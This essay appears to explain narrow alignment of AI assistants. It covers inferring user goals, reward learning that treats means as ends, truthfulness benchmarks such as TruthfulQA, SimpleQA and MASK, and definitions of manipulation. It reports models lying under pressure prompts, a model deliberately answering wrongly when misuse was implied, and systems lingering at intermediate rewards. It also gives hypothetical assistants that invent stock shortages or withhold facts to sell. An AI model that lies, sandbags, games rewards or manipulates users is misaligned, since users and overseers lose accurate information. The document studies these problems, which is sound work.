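For any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner produces *π* when given that reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce *π*. Every possible set of goals therefore fits everything the person does. More data would not help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict the person perfectly.

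Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here too. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take a sensible explanation (*p*, *R*) and reverse both parts, so that the person has the opposite goals and pursues them in the opposite way. If −*p* is the planner that treats any goal as its negative, then:

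(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

The two reversals cancel out and add almost nothing to the program, so the observer cannot use simplicity to tell whether the user wants something or wants to avoid it. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as that she values doing exactly what she does. A realistic explanation has to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make the realistic explanation more complex than the useless ones, but they offer this as a conjecture. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

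Without assumptions about how the person reasons, the assistant could serve her goals badly whatever it does. For any course of action it takes, some set of goals that fits her behaviour would make the loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

People nevertheless make reasonable guesses about what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* that observation alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. For example, people assume that someone who overspends and then complains about her bank balance did not want to be poor. Language models learn from text full of these judgements, so they probably absorb many of the same assumptions. This would explain how an assistant can produce a plausible list of the user's goals despite the theorem.

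The user may not share these assumptions, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. Asking the user about her goals gives better evidence than watching her order dinner, but the assistant still has to decide how far to trust her answer, because people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

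Immediate intent raises a milder form of the same problem. When somebody asks for a shorter report, the assistant can usually assume she chose her words fairly sensibly, and she will see the result within a minute and can correct it. But if the assistant misreads why she orders takeaways, years may pass before anybody notices.

### When there is no single goal to find

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has a true reward function, which the observer cannot identify. But she may not have one for some questions. The essay *Humans are not agents* describes a hypothetical person who does not want to live beyond a hundred, but who wants, every year, to live until the next. Together, her yearly wishes amount to a wish to live forever, which contradicts her wish to die by a hundred.

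She might have a *meta-preference*, a preference about which of her preferences should prevail. But people often have no settled meta-preference, and the way someone frames the question can create one. In the essay, whoever plans her diary must arrange for her to meet one of two philosophers. One would permanently persuade her to follow her long-term preference, and the other her short-term one. A planner who wanted only to satisfy her preferences would therefore have to decide what they were going to be.

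The story leaves out that a real assistant could present both arguments, and that most people can reconsider. Still, the assistant has to put one argument first, and if she has no settled view, the order might affect her answer. The influence can also build up over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in users' goals among the possible effects of prolonged use. An assistant that set out to learn what she wants over a lifetime would therefore also be changing what she wants.

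Some conflicts between short- and long-term preferences are less open. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing language models for well-being, mentions smokers who enjoy smoking but despise the habit. If a smoker has firmly decided to quit, it is reasonable to treat the craving as an obstacle to her goal. Another smoker may have weighed the risks and decided that the pleasure is worth it, without being mistaken about any fact. A narrow assistant can leave such questions to the user. If the woman in the essay asks for a cardiologist when she is 99, it can find her one without deciding whether she should want to reach 101.

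### How reward learning treats means as ends

Even a person with clear and consistent goals can mislead a system that learns from her choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show whether vegetables are an end for her or a means to health.

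Confusing the two can do more harm than serving the wrong dessert. Suppose a user wants to eat at a restaurant. Dinner is worth 10 to her and ends the task. A reservation is worth nothing in itself, but it lets her have dinner one step later. She discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, so she rates holding the reservation at 0.9 × 10 = 9. This rating is sensible because it reflects the dinner she expects.

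Now suppose a system treats this 9 as a reward that it earns at every step while it holds the reservation. By its own count, holding the reservation forever is worth:

9 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.9² × 9 + … = 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90

Holding it for one step and then going on to dinner is worth:

9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18

The system therefore never goes to dinner. For the user, holding the reservation forever is worth 0 and going on to dinner is worth 9, so the system has reversed her ranking. A much smaller error would have the same effect. If the system counts the reservation as worth *x* per step, holding it forever scores 10*x* and going to dinner scores *x* + 9. It prefers to wait whenever *x* exceeds 1, a ninth of her rating.

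Marklund and colleagues study the same confusion with average reward per step instead of discounting. They distinguish the *reward* of a situation, which is what it is worth in itself, from its *value*, which includes the rewards that a person expects to follow. A system confuses the two to degree *β* if, apart from a change of scale, it optimises:

*r̂* = (1 − *β*)*r* + *βV*

Here *r* is the true reward, *V* is the value and *r̂* is what the system has learned. Their example has three states. The system is usually in a common state, where the reward is 0, and at each step it has a small chance *ε* of moving to an intermediate state. The reward there is −1, but the system can then reach the goal, which gives a reward of *M* and returns it to the common state.

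With *M* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the system mistakenly assigns a reward of 5 to the intermediate state, staying there appears to earn 5 per step and completing cycles only about 1.03. The system therefore stays, and the user loses 1 at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to this outcome if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough.

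The confusion can arise from an ordinary method of reward learning, which shows people two short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the one with the higher total reward. People also care where a clip ends. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot on a grid that earns a reward only when it reaches some treasure. If neither clip reaches the treasure, people will still tend to prefer the one in which the robot gets closer. The method predicts indifference in this case, so it accounts for the preference by treating getting closer as rewarding in itself. When people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge them by value, the method learns the value function instead of the reward, even with unlimited data. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

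Researchers have seen something like this in video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but a system trained on people's preferences climbed to the top and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A system that had learned to treat each short success as a goal in itself might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming and provide no more successes.

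The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble elsewhere when a system can rarely revisit the goal but can easily linger at a step towards it. An agent that manages a task for weeks has many more chances to linger than a chatbot trained on one reply at a time. One proposed remedy is to learn reward and value separately, using a model of choice that accounts for people's expectations. But the separation may never be perfect, and even a small error can cause the same problem.

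The confusion matters especially for long-term goals, because nearly everything a user can judge during a conversation is a means to those goals. She can rate a revision timetable or a savings plan before she can rate the career or house it is meant to lead to. Her ratings therefore reflect both what she wants and what she believes will work.

### Why feedback comes too soon

Those beliefs may be wrong, and a rating at the end of a conversation cannot show this, because the user can only base it on what she knows at the time. A programmer who asks for code can run it before she rates the answer. Suppose half of the answers work, and programmers approve of 90% of the working ones and 10% of the others. An approving rating then raises the probability that the code works from 50% to 90%.

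Career advice gives her much less to go on. Suppose half of it turns out well, and that users approve of 80% of the good advice and 75% of the bad, because both sound convincing. After an approving rating, the probability that the advice is good is:

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.52

The developer learns almost nothing about the result from the user's rating, which may even be higher for a reply that leads to a worse result. Dragan gives the example of a user with an addiction she would ideally like to be rid of. In the moment, she may approve of a reply that feeds the addiction and dislike one that tells her to stop.

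Anderson and colleagues observe that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation later changed a user's behaviour or solved her problem, because finding out requires contacting her again. Even if developers followed up, they would face a *credit-assignment problem*, the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions caused a result. A user's career, for example, depends on her employer, her family and the economy, as well as on hundreds of replies from the assistant. If a new version raised the share of good outcomes from 50% to 52%, a standard trial would need to follow roughly 10,000 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

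The available studies are far shorter than a career. Mitchell and colleagues describe controlled trials that ran for three to twelve weeks. They also warn that participants drop out, and that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) adds that such evidence usually appears after developers have built the model and rarely influences its training. Immediate ratings are easier to collect and more plentiful, so developers train models on them.

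Measuring over a longer period does not by itself reveal what users want. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems, whose designers moved from counting clicks to optimising for "long-term value" but mostly measured it by whether people kept using the platform. A person may return every day for years to a service she wishes she could quit. Developers can also collect feedback after the user has seen some of the results, but they still have to decide when to ask her and which results to count.

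## What makes an answer truthful, and how is that tested?

A narrowly aligned assistant that has worked out what its user wants still has to give her a true answer. Suppose the shopper asks whether another laptop has a slot for her camera's memory card, and it does. The shop's assistant could reply in four ways:

| What the assistant represents as true | What it tells her | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
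| There is a slot | "Yes, it has one" | Yes | Yes |
| There is no slot | "No, it doesn't" | No | Yes |
| There is no slot | "Yes, it has one" | Yes | No |
| There is a slot | "No, it doesn't" | No | No |

*Truthfulness* means saying only what is true, and *honesty* means saying only what the system itself represents as true. If a shopper asks about a laptop that has a slot, an assistant that learned the specifications from an outdated web page could honestly tell her that the laptop has none. An assistant with the same wrong information, but built to close the sale, might tell her that it has one, which would be true but dishonest. An assistant that has the right information and tells her there is no slot, perhaps to steer her towards a more expensive laptop, is lying.

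*Calibration* means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right. If the assistant gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. One answer isn't enough to measure calibration. Calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. If half the laptops in the shop have a slot, an assistant could say "50%" each time it is asked whether a laptop has one, and be perfectly calibrated without helping anybody.

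Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write truthfulness and honesty as conditions on every statement *S*:

Truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.

Honest: if the system states *S*, then the system believes *S*.

A system is *undeluded* if everything it believes is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful. But a system that never states anything is truthful too, so a useful test has to measure how many questions a system answers as well as how often it is wrong.

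### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues argue for requiring AI systems to be truthful rather than honest, even though people usually blame a speaker more for lying than for being mistaken. If a system says that a laptop has a slot, anyone can check whether it does, but it is much harder to establish what the system believes. A developer could also evade an honesty rule by making a system especially hard to interpret. And a large system could say something false without any one part being responsible for a lie. Similarly, if a spokeswoman sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know is false, the company has arguably lied although she hasn't.

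An honesty rule could encourage false beliefs. Suppose training rewards an assistant for telling shoppers that every laptop suits them, and penalises it for contradicting its own beliefs. The assistant can satisfy both demands by forming the false belief that every laptop is suitable.

No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators would judge how likely a statement is to be false using everything known, including facts discovered later. They would judge separately whether a system could have known better at the time.

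In one example, an AI system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB band. Evaluators could ask similar AI systems about the same hats. If almost all of them gave a more accurate answer or replied "I don't know", the claim was negligent. Evaluators should not adjust this standard for how capable the system is, because companies could then escape blame by deploying weak systems.

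This comparison fails if every hat seller's system has the same incentive to exaggerate. Evaluators could instead give statements accuracy scores from 0 to 1 and train benchmark systems to predict them. A statement would be negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark systems scored it below a set threshold. An ambiguous statement's score would be weighted by how many listeners take each meaning. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. If 90% of listeners would take it to mean tallest, the statement would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

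Somebody has to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues see risks in this. Political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda, or a well-meaning institution could gradually turn its mistakes into dogma. They would therefore concentrate on egregious untruths, treat many judgements as provisional, and allow systems to express almost any view as long as they expressed enough doubt. A system could even suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Informed people disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, so it would be negligent for a system to deny this confidently, but not to deny it with hedging.

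These safeguards protect unusual opinions better than they protect against a captured evaluator. Someone still has to decide which questions are settled and how much doubt is enough, and a captured institution could declare a disputed question settled. This hardly matters when the question is whether a laptop has a memory-card slot, since the shopper can look, but it matters much more for political questions and for answers that users cannot check themselves.

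### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Many false answers are guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

Pretraining is part of the explanation. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from other facts and may not learn a date it has seen only once. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, a calibrated model fresh from pretraining should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. A system could still avoid hallucination in principle by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

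Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

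Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One replies "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong, so it scores 70 and ranks higher despite giving users 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty has to be *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75%, this is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, which does not match its own formula.) A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect:

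*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

The result is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. "I don't know" always scores 0, so the best choice depends on the model's confidence:

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | Answer |

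Under this rule the cautious model still scores 60, while the guessing model scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

The right threshold depends on what the answer is for. A user writing a pub quiz may welcome a guess, but a guess about a drug dose would be reckless. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can suit both uses, and testers can ask it the same questions at several thresholds to see whether it adjusts. At a threshold of 90%, for example, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right. This tests a kind of calibration without requiring the model to state a percentage in every reply.

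The account of the incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it by retraining a model under the new scoring. A penalty will help only if the model has a usable estimate of its own confidence. They point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, though they note that later training can weaken calibration.

### TruthfulQA

Models also produce falsehoods because people do. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests how often models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions in 38 categories. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

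The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly. They tried these on GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without trying them on the model. Models answered in full sentences. The researchers judged the answers by a strict, literal standard that counts a claim as false if it is true only within astrology.

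The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models generally did worse. The largest in one family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller, probably because it had learned people's misconceptions more thoroughly. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues report in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that this trend has since reversed.

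Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful. Because a model could therefore get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing every question, they also measured informativeness. Outside researchers disagreed with some of their reference answers. One disputed 7% of a sample of 100 questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of another's 250 answers as false. They suspected that the outside researchers were mistaken in some of these cases, but the disagreement shows on a small scale how hard it can be to decide what is true. The correct answer to some questions also depends on the place or date, as with what is legal to carry in the United States. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extended the test beyond English, found that models did worse on such questions than on questions of universal knowledge.

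The multiple-choice version has a more serious flaw. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. The test's creators explained the problem in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. Each question had one right option and four or five wrong ones, and the wrong ones were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. The original method had the model rate the probability of each answer separately, but many later testers showed all the options at once.

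The creators replaced this version with one that has only two options per question, but the wording still hints at the answer. *judging by the cover*, an audit from the University of Utah, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of false ones. If the two rates are independent within each pair, a test-taker who always picks the option that opens with a negation, and guesses at random when both or neither does, will score about 60% without reading a question. Scoring modestly above chance on the two-option version is therefore weak evidence of truthfulness.

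### Short factual questions

Newer tests record abstentions separately from mistakes. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short questions collected to be difficult for GPT-4. Each question has a single indisputable answer, and a grader marks the model's reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as it could and not attempt those it was not confident about. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on testing for hallucinations, the set has 4,326 questions, whose answers must be supported by evidence and should not change over time.

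Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were nevertheless wrong, and the set contained near-duplicates and too many questions on certain topics. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned it up and reduced it to 1,000 questions. They rank models by *F1*, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, then:

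F1 = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*)

On F1, the cautious model from the earlier example scores 120/160 = 0.75 and the guessing model scores 140/200 = 0.70, which reverses their ranking by accuracy. *Thomson* (2026), a paper about a new model, describes abstention as "neither free nor fatal" under this measure.

F1 still discourages guessing much less than a penalty of 3 does. Under its formula, one more guess raises the expected F1 whenever the guess's chance of being right is greater than half the current score. The cautious model, with an F1 of 0.75, would gain by guessing whenever it was more than 37.5% confident. The guessing model scored lower only because just 25% of its extra guesses were right.

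Haas and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.6 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the score does not describe the best models of late 2026. The test measures what a model recalls without tools. An assistant that searches the web may answer many of the same questions correctly, although Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scoring still rewards it for guessing when the search finds nothing.

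A user who uploads a report needs the assistant to be accurate about it. FACTS Grounding, another test in the *Thomson* paper, tests this with 860 tasks, using source material of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as medicine and law. Three language models judge whether each long answer stays within what the material supports. A model can pass by faithfully summarising a document that is itself wrong, so the test covers only part of truthfulness.

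### MASK

Factual tests cannot separate a mistaken model from a lying one, because graders see only whether its answer is right. Ren and colleagues designed MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, to make this distinction. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a fact that the researchers can check. One concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, when the actual figure was 11.4%. For most examples, the procedure is:

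1. The researchers give the model a *pressure prompt*, which describes a situation where a false statement would serve some other aim. The task might be to write a press statement that would read better with a false figure.
2. They ask about the same fact three times without the pressure. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about it. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief.
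3. Another language model translates each reply into a definite position, such as "above 5%". It records vague replies as evasive. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
4. A program compares these positions. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the model has lied. If the belief contradicts the facts, the model is inaccurate.

MASK compares an assistant's statements with its beliefs, so a true statement can count as a lie. An assistant that believes the laptop has no slot but tells the shopper it has one would be lying by this measure, even if the laptop does have one.

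*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later study that used MASK, lists its six kinds of pressure. Some prompts press the model to misreport well-known facts, invent statistics or defend a falsehood it has already told. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation. In the remaining kind, the system's instructions privately give the model facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. The researchers skip the belief questions for this kind because the model has already been given the facts.

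Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the main models they listed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, followed by Llama 3.1 405B at 28.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%. No model in their main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded, refused or shown no clear belief in at least 27%. The prompts were designed to produce lies, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models lied in ordinary use. The models are also from early 2025 and long out of date.

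The researchers also compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings match exactly, and −1 means that they are opposite. These results do not show that extra computation causes lying, because the models also differed in how their developers fine-tuned them.

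Two checks support the measurements. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result in 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its earlier reply had been true. Its reports of having lied matched the test result in 83.6% of the cases where it had not been evasive. This agreement is good, but there is enough error that a difference of one or two points between models means little. A plain instruction to be honest improved the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and by 8.8% for the larger Llama-2-13B, which still left many lies.

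For narrow alignment, it matters whom the model deceives. An assistant that writes a misleading press statement at a user's request may be helping to deceive the public, but it is not deceiving the user. MASK counts this as a lie, just as it does when a shop's instructions lead the assistant to misinform a shopper. Only the second case is a failure to be honest with the user. An overall rate of lying combines the two, so it doesn't show how far users can trust what a model tells them. MASK's honesty score also treats evasion as acceptable, so a model could get a perfect score by never giving a clear answer.

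### What the tests miss

An assistant can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose the shopper asks about a laptop that cannot run her editing software, and the assistant truthfully replies that it has the fastest processor in the shop and a very good screen. A factual test would find no error in the reply. MASK would not record a lie either, because Ren and colleagues chose to measure only explicit falsehoods, not omissions. Selecting true facts to mislead someone can also be manipulation.

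Evans and colleagues count this as a failure of *broad truthfulness*, a standard that includes not using true statements to mislead, but which they consider too vague to adopt first. They suggest that users ask follow-up questions instead, which they call *truthfulness amplification*. The shopper could ask, "Would I change my mind if I researched this laptop for a day?" An assistant that avoids negligent falsehoods would have to admit that she might. This works only if the assistant can and will answer such questions, and the user suspects that something is missing.

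Tests can also miss rare falsehoods. If a system states a negligent falsehood in one of every 1,000 replies on average, a test with 1,000 questions has about a 37% chance of finding none. Evans and colleagues add that the test questions have to resemble what people actually ask. A model that does well on trivia might still do badly on questions about the laptops a particular shop sells.

Testing is also difficult because testers have to infer what a model believes. Ren and colleagues define belief by consistent answers to neutral questions, and they found that larger models answer more consistently, which makes the definition more plausible. They also avoided pressure prompts that claim to offer new evidence, since these might change the model's belief rather than make it lie. But a model can also be consistent by repeating the same falsehood everywhere. An assistant trained to praise a shop's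 own brand in every conversation would do so even in response to a tester's neutral questions. MASK would record the assistant as honest but mistaken, even if it had the correct information and could use it in other tasks.

Researchers can sometimes expose such a gap because they already know the right answer. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a setting in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied that the user would misuse the right ones. The researchers used this and four other settings to compare methods for detecting lies and making models more honest. They gave the methods no task-specific training data, because the methods matter most when nobody can check the model's answer.

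## What counts as manipulating a user?

An assistant can mislead a shopper using only true statements, so narrow alignment requires more than truthfulness. The assistant must also avoid *manipulation*, which is influencing someone by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. It may still use *rational persuasion*, which is changing someone's mind with relevant facts and reasons they can examine. Philosophers, AI developers and lawmakers agree on many examples of manipulation but disagree about whether it has to be hidden, intended or harmful.

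Suppose the shopper edits short clips and is choosing between two laptops. One costs £900 and would handle her work easily. The other costs £1,400, and the shop earns more on it. The assistant could reply in four ways:

| Reply | What the assistant tells her |
|---|---|
| Full comparison | "The £1,400 laptop exports video about 40% faster and has a better screen. For short clips like yours, the £900 one is fast enough." |
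| Selected facts | "The £1,400 laptop exports video about 40% faster, has a better screen and comes with twice the memory." |
| Invented shortage | "We have only two of the £1,400 laptops left, and they'll be gone by tonight." (The shop has sixty.) |
| Open recommendation | "I'd choose the £1,400 laptop, in case you move on to longer films. The £900 one is enough for what you do now, and you should know that the shop earns more on the other." |

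### How manipulation differs from persuasion

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation by how the influence works, building on a 2024 framework by El-Sayed and colleagues. They use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The other person changes her mind only if these survive her own scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens her capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

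Akbulut and colleagues separate manipulation from coercion, which removes options by force, and from nudging, which changes how someone encounters the options. They treat deception as manipulation that works by deliberately causing a false belief. Deception can be manipulative even when it leaves a person's reasoning intact. A shopper may sensibly hurry to buy a laptop because an assistant told her that only two are left, but if the assistant gave her a false figure to control her choice, she hasn't made an informed decision.

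On this definition, manipulation always does one kind of harm, because it disregards the person's right to think a decision through. Akbulut and colleagues call this *process harm*. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the influence works and the resulting change is bad for the person. If the shopper ignores the invented shortage and buys the £900 laptop, she suffers no outcome harm, but the assistant has still tried to manipulate her.

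The philosopher Robert Noggle, whose work the DeepMind researchers draw on, looks instead at the state of mind a manipulator tries to produce. In a 1996 paper he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. A belief should be true, for example, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. He argued that manipulating someone means trying to move one of these away from its standard. In recent work he calls the result a "faulty mental state".

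Noggle's account explains why some emotional appeals are acceptable. If an assistant warns a user that she will lose her only copy of a film unless she saves it, she may be frightened, but her fear fits the facts. The 1996 version applies the standard as the influencer sees it, so a salesman who makes a shopper anxious because he mistakenly believes the laptops are running out is not manipulating the shopper. Applying this version to an AI system requires knowing what the system represents as true, which is as hard here as in tests of honesty.

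### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The word "deliberately" also causes trouble, since it is unclear what a language model is trying to do. Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), break manipulation into four dimensions that researchers can apply to machines without assuming that machines have minds:

- Incentive: whether training rewarded the system for changing people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
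- Intent: whether the system acts as if it were planning to bring about such a change.
- Covertness: how far the person is unaware of the influence, or of how it works.
- Harm: whether the influence leaves the person worse off.

Under one proposed definition, a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone, whether or not this harms the person.

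Suppose developers trained a laptop-selling assistant to maximise sales, and it learned that shoppers buy more when it leaves out certain facts. It could do this without any thought like "I will fool her". An experimenter could swap the profit margins on a fast laptop and a light one and see what the assistant then mentions. If it praises speed when the fast laptop earns more and lightness when the light one does, it is acting as if it planned to steer shoppers towards the more profitable laptop.

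Covertness is the most disputed of the four dimensions. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, also define AI manipulation as a system covertly steering a person towards an objective hidden from her. Yet people often recognise guilt trips and nagging, and still call them manipulative. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of a manipulative chatbot, and found that it was often so blatant that participants noticed its manipulative intent unaided. One participant could tell that it was pushing her somewhere but not how. A person may therefore know that she is being influenced without knowing how or why, so a definition based on covertness has to specify whether the influence itself, its method or its purpose must be hidden.

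### The EU's rule

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold because it bans certain uses of AI outright. It covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. A technique is banned only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if distorting behaviour is either the objective or the effect, so intent matters less than it does to Noggle.

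The definitions differ on manipulation that benefits the person being manipulated. Suppose a fitness assistant lies to a man who rarely exercises, telling him that all his neighbours have finished their walks for the week. He feels left behind and starts walking regularly. Six months later he is healthier and glad of it.

DeepMind's researchers would call this manipulation, because the assistant misrepresented the facts to exploit the man's wish to keep up with other people. It caused process harm but no outcome harm. Noggle would agree if the assistant internally represented the claim as false, because it gave the man a false belief. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on how the developers built the assistant. It manipulated him if training had rewarded it for getting people to exercise and it acted as if it were planning to do so. If a programmer had written the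 sentence into the app, the programmer would be the manipulator. Article 5 would not ban the assistant in any of these cases, because the man came to no harm.

Narrow alignment follows the DeepMind definition here. The assistant decided what would be good for the man and bypassed his judgement to achieve it, which a narrowly aligned system is not supposed to do. He may have wanted help to exercise, but he didn't ask for false information about his neighbours.

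This definition differs from Article 5 partly because the two have different purposes. Akbulut and colleagues need something they can measure before a developer releases a model, when they can reliably observe only the model's behaviour. They also cannot ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, and they point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. If 100,000 shoppers each overspend by £500, together they lose £50 million. A legislator, by contrast, has reason to be cautious about banning every sales technique that makes people think slightly less carefully.

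### The four replies

Applied to the laptop assistant, the definitions give these answers:

| Reply | Akbulut and colleagues | Noggle | Carroll and colleagues | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Allowed |
| Selected facts | Manipulation, if chosen to mislead | Manipulation, if chosen to mislead | Manipulation, if the assistant acts on an incentive to sell | Probably allowed |
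| Invented shortage | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation, if the assistant acts on an incentive to sell | Probably allowed |
| Open recommendation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Allowed |

The full comparison may well change the shopper's mind, but it does so with facts that she can check against her own needs.

The selected facts are harder to judge because every reply leaves something out, and no shopper wants to read every specification. An omission becomes misleading when the missing fact would probably change the shopper's decision and the assistant can tell that it would. The shopper has said that she edits short clips, so the assistant can tell that the £900 laptop will do, which is the fact that matters most to her. If the assistant leaves this out because a sale earns more, the reply is manipulative rather than mistaken.

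The invented shortage is a false claim that also puts her under time pressure, which discourages her from checking it. In the table, the assistant is assumed to have had the right stock figure, since an honest mistake is not manipulation. Article 5 probably does not cover even the deliberate version, since few courts would call an extra £500 on a working laptop significant harm. However, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans shops in the EU from falsely telling consumers that a product will be available only for a very limited time to rush them.

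The open recommendation is acceptable because it includes the fact that counts against it. Disclosing the shop's earnings would not be enough on its own. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias still gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A shopper might even trust the assistant more for being frank.

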